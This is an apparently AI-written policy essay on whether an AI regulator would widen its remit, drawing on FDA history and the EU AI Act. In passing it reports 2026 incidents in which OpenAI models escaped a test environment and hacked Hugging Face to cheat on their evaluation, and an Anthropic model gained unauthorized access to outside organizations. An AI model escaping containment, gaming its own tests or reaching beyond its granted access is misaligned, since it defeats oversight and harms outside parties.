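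The remaining conditions concern what the regulator can see. A drug company can hardly run trials in secret, because the FDA has to permit them and hospitals take part. It would also struggle to sell an unapproved drug, since insurers would not pay for it. Even so, five years after the FDA approved its new drugs of 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. AI developers have much more privacy, although data centre owners might notice the largest training runs because they use so much computing power. A regulator that can see little of what companies do has a reason to ask for inspectors and access to documents. These would increase its power over the companies it already regulates, but would not by themselves extend its remit to others.

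Carpenter and Ezell thought the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI were enforcing the rules and the lack of reliable signs of catastrophic risk. They still thought it was possible, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop. But they recognized that learning from mistakes is a poor plan if an early one could be catastrophic.

Some of this has changed since 2024. European law now defines which models need the closest supervision, and testers can count at least one dangerous behaviour, as Britain's institute did after its agents acted against real people in July. But the institute was counting something it had already seen happen, so its count does little about dangers nobody has imagined.

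The regulator's ability to observe AI development has improved more in law than in practice. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By comparison, American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, by Carpenter and Ezell's count. New frontier models may also be technically harder to monitor. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about claims that they are, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

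### Reasons to expect expansion

AI incidents are frequent, and the public hears about many of them. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on their own evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes a Euronews report that an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The British institute's tests went wrong the same summer. By contrast, 24 years passed between the elixir deaths of 1937 and the news about thalidomide.

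Each incident gives people a reason to ask what the regulator was doing. Brando Benifei, who guided the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that Europe had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He was criticizing the Office over an attack that happened before it could enforce its rules. In Carpenter's account, criticism like this makes officials want to act. However, people may get used to incidents that do them no harm.

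The harms of delay are harder to see. A patient who would have benefited from a better diagnostic program will probably never know that a regulator held it back. But this difference may be smaller for AI than for drugs, because AI developers are rich and can demonstrate a finished model in public. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, for example, the model's users knew what they had lost.

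A regulator that tests unreleased models would also have evidence that hardly anyone else could check. Bertelli and Busuioc describe how an agency can tell politicians that it has a unique ability they need to get the result they want. Politicians would find this claim hard to dispute if the evidence was confidential. The claim might still be wrong. Other regulators admired Britain's Financial Services Authority until the 2008 crisis exposed its weaknesses. Bertelli and Busuioc also note that agencies dislike reversing their decisions because it makes them look bad. An AI regulator that had widened its remit because of a danger that turned out to be small might therefore be slow to narrow it again.

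### Reasons to expect restraint

An AI regulator would depend on the companies it supervised. The British institute could not test Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic did not provide it. Legal access solves only part of the problem. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the AI Office still relies partly on developers' own criteria for compliance, and that developers need not disclose how they decide what "safe" means or when to stop testing. Carey, a legal scholar, argues that the AI Act leaves key decisions about what counts as a "systemic risk" to private companies. A regulator would also have to hire many of its experts from developers, and some of these experts would hope to return.

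But this dependence mostly protects the largest companies. A regulator could still extend its remit to small developers, who have less to withhold, and the largest companies might even support the change. Philip Morris, the market leader in tobacco, backed the FDA's authority over the industry when it expected the rules to suit its position.

American courts would be a stronger restraint. Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, so they could reject a regulator's broad reading of "frontier model". The AI Now Institute advises legislators to give any new agency explicit authority to interpret unclear terms, because laws on such a fast-changing technology will always contain them. Even then, a court might rule that Congress had delegated too much of its power. The regulator's remit may therefore depend more on how Congress drafts the law than on its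 officials' ambition.

Political leaders could also stop a regulator from expanding or push it to expand. The White House directed most of the American government's interventions in 2026, and an agency in the Commerce Department would find it hard to resist similar orders. Europe's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it could not easily widen its remit against the commissioners' wishes.

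Finally, the regulator might not want a wider remit. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need authorization before training a large model. The regulator would then set safety requirements during training and check the evidence for each before release. An agency that had approved every stage could hardly deny responsibility for a disaster, so its officials might refuse to cover models they could not test well, much as Andrew von Eschenbach did not want the FDA's name on cigarettes.

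The most likely form of growth is therefore stricter demands on companies the regulator already covers. Officials need little outside agreement to do this, and the FDA did it for decades. Extending the remit to smaller developers or ordinary businesses would require much more help from legislators and courts.

### Harm from a model below the threshold

Suppose a regulator licenses every model that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Criminals then use a model trained with a third as many operations to shut down hospital computers in several cities, and patients die. The regulator has already tested larger models for this ability, so it has the skills to assess smaller ones. Legislators consider offering it authority over the smaller models.

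| Account | What the regulator does first | If legislators offer authority but no money | If they also offer generous funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reputation | Seeks authority if people blame it, and otherwise explains that the model was outside its remit | Accepts if people blame it | Accepts if people blame it |
| Budget | Proposes a lower threshold together with new staff or fees | Refuses, or holds out for money | Accepts, whoever people blame |
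| Task avoidance | Stresses the limits of its job and suggests another agency | Refuses | Refuses if the work would bring controversy or blur its mission |

The best test of these accounts would be how the regulator responds if people blame it for the deaths and it is offered the job without extra money. If it accepts, it is probably not motivated by its budget or a wish to avoid work. If it refuses but takes the job once money is available, the budget account fits better. If it refuses both offers, it probably wants to avoid the task. A researcher would have to establish whom people blamed before looking at the response.

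Officials who simply wanted to prevent more deaths would also accept a wider remit without funding. A danger hidden from the public would help to distinguish them from officials protecting their agency's reputation. For example, the regulator might have private evidence that other small models can help people make a poison. If it pursues that danger as hard as the one in the headlines, concern for its reputation is a poor explanation.

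For the test to work, the unfunded offer has to involve work that the agency can do with its existing staff. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a proper review takes one reviewer a year and the regulator has 36 reviewers. It can easily handle 12 large models a year, but if a lower threshold brings in 150, each gets about a quarter of a proper review. Even an agency worried about its reputation might then refuse the offer, because it would become responsible for failures it had no time to prevent.

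### A remit fixed in statute

The most obvious way to stop a regulator from expanding is to define its remit precisely. The EU's AI Act sets a numerical threshold, but it requires the European Commission to change that threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. *Article 51*, in the Commission's official online text, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", and its developer has extra duties.

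*Article 52* also lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and revise some of the criteria for doing so. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons. If the hospital attack happened in Europe, the AI Office might therefore need only a Commission decision to cover the smaller model. That decision would be good evidence about the Commission's motives, especially if it acted on a famous incident and ignored an obscure one that was just as serious.

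The remit can also grow if nobody does anything. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law, the code of practice for developers was based on the assumption that about 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties. Estimates suggest that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. If the Commission raised the threshold to cover only the most capable models, it would be narrowing its own remit, which neither the budget account nor a simple theory of power-hungry agencies would predict.

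European legislators have already widened the Office's role. The Digital Omnibus, a law in force since July 27, 2026, made the AI Office solely responsible for most AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The law also covers AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and lets the Office inspect premises, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* adds that the Commission must give the Office adequate staff and money. The Commission had proposed the law in 2025, so the incidents of summer 2026 did not prompt it. Its stated purpose was to simplify the rules, and it is simpler for a company to deal with one supervisor than with 27.

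Since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Companies still do not need its approval before a release. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents after deciding that their voluntary disclosures were insufficient, and the Commission asked for more details in November. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December.

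So far the Office has mainly used powers it already had. But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. OpenAI's models escaped during a test, not while a customer was using them. If the Office insists that the Act applies, it will come closer to claiming jurisdiction.

A statutory remit is a good safeguard against expansion only if someone outside the agency has to agree to change it. Even then, officials can reinterpret the existing wording, as the FDA did when it applied its 1938 definition of a drug to cigarettes.

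### Expiry dates, investigators and separate testers

Legislators could make the regulator's powers expire unless they renew them. This would give them a regular chance to reconsider the agency, but it would also create a bill that has to pass, to which the agency's supporters could attach more authority. The FDA's user fees, for example, expire unless Congress renews them. Congress used the 2007 renewal to give the FDA new powers over drug safety, and the VALID Act, which would have added more, nearly passed with another renewal in 2022. An expiry date on one contested power might be a better way to limit the agency, because Congress could let that power lapse without closing the agency.

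Independent accident investigators have a better record than agencies that investigate themselves. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates air accidents and makes recommendations, but the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. By contrast, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, two successive Federal Reserve officials drew opposite lessons about its supervision, each supporting a policy the official already favoured. An independent investigator could check whether a regulator had lacked the power to prevent a harm or had failed to use it. It might well recommend more power for the regulator, but it would gain nothing from doing so. For AI, the investigator would need a legal right to see developers' records, since otherwise it would depend on developers as much as the regulator does.

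Regulators could also report the harm from both delay and approval. The FDA's experience suggests they should always publish the two together. Deadlines made its reviews much faster, but drugs it approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. The harm from delay is difficult to estimate, but researchers could compare countries, as economists did with new drugs in Britain and America. If a regulator held back a model for six months while people elsewhere used it, researchers could look for the benefits that people in the regulator's country had missed and the harms they had avoided.

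If testing were separated from licensing, the people who look for dangers would not gain power by finding them. There is little direct evidence on whether this works. In the 1990s an outside contractor reached the same conclusion as FDA staff in all five of the reviews it did for the agency. Splitting agencies for related reasons has had mixed results. Five years after Congress separated nuclear regulation from promotion, at least one of the new regulator's commissioners thought the agency was still nurturing the industry. The government kept offshore leasing and safety apart for only 16 years.

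Carpenter and Ezell give a reason not to separate testing and the veto completely. Drug companies follow the FDA's testing standards because they need its approval, so testing and the veto reinforce each other. A tester without a veto, such as the British institute, lacks this influence over companies. As one compromise, the licensing agency could make companies submit their models to an independent tester.

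### The danger of a remit that is too narrow

All of these safeguards could also prevent a regulator from acting against serious harm. In 1937, after a poisonous drug had killed children, the FDA could seize it only because its maker had called it an elixir. An AI regulator with a strict threshold could be just as powerless against the model that shut down the hospitals, if that model fell below the threshold. The AI Now Institute objected that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the Biden administration used in its 2023 order on AI, excluded every system then in use. It also argued that the risk from AI depends heavily on where people use it, which the amount of computing does not measure.

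Dividing the work among several regulators can also leave gaps. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that the EU's Digital Omnibus keeps AI used by police, border authorities and courts outside the AI Office's sole control. National authorities are supposed to supervise these uses. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 countries had told the Commission whom to contact about this kind of supervision, 高 reports.

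Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to report serious dangers just outside its remit, and deciding for themselves who should deal with them. This duty would prevent officials who wanted to avoid new tasks from keeping quiet about a danger, whereas Israel's banking regulator tended to keep quiet about problems outside its jurisdiction. An ambitious regulator could use the reports to campaign for more power, but it would have to do so in public.
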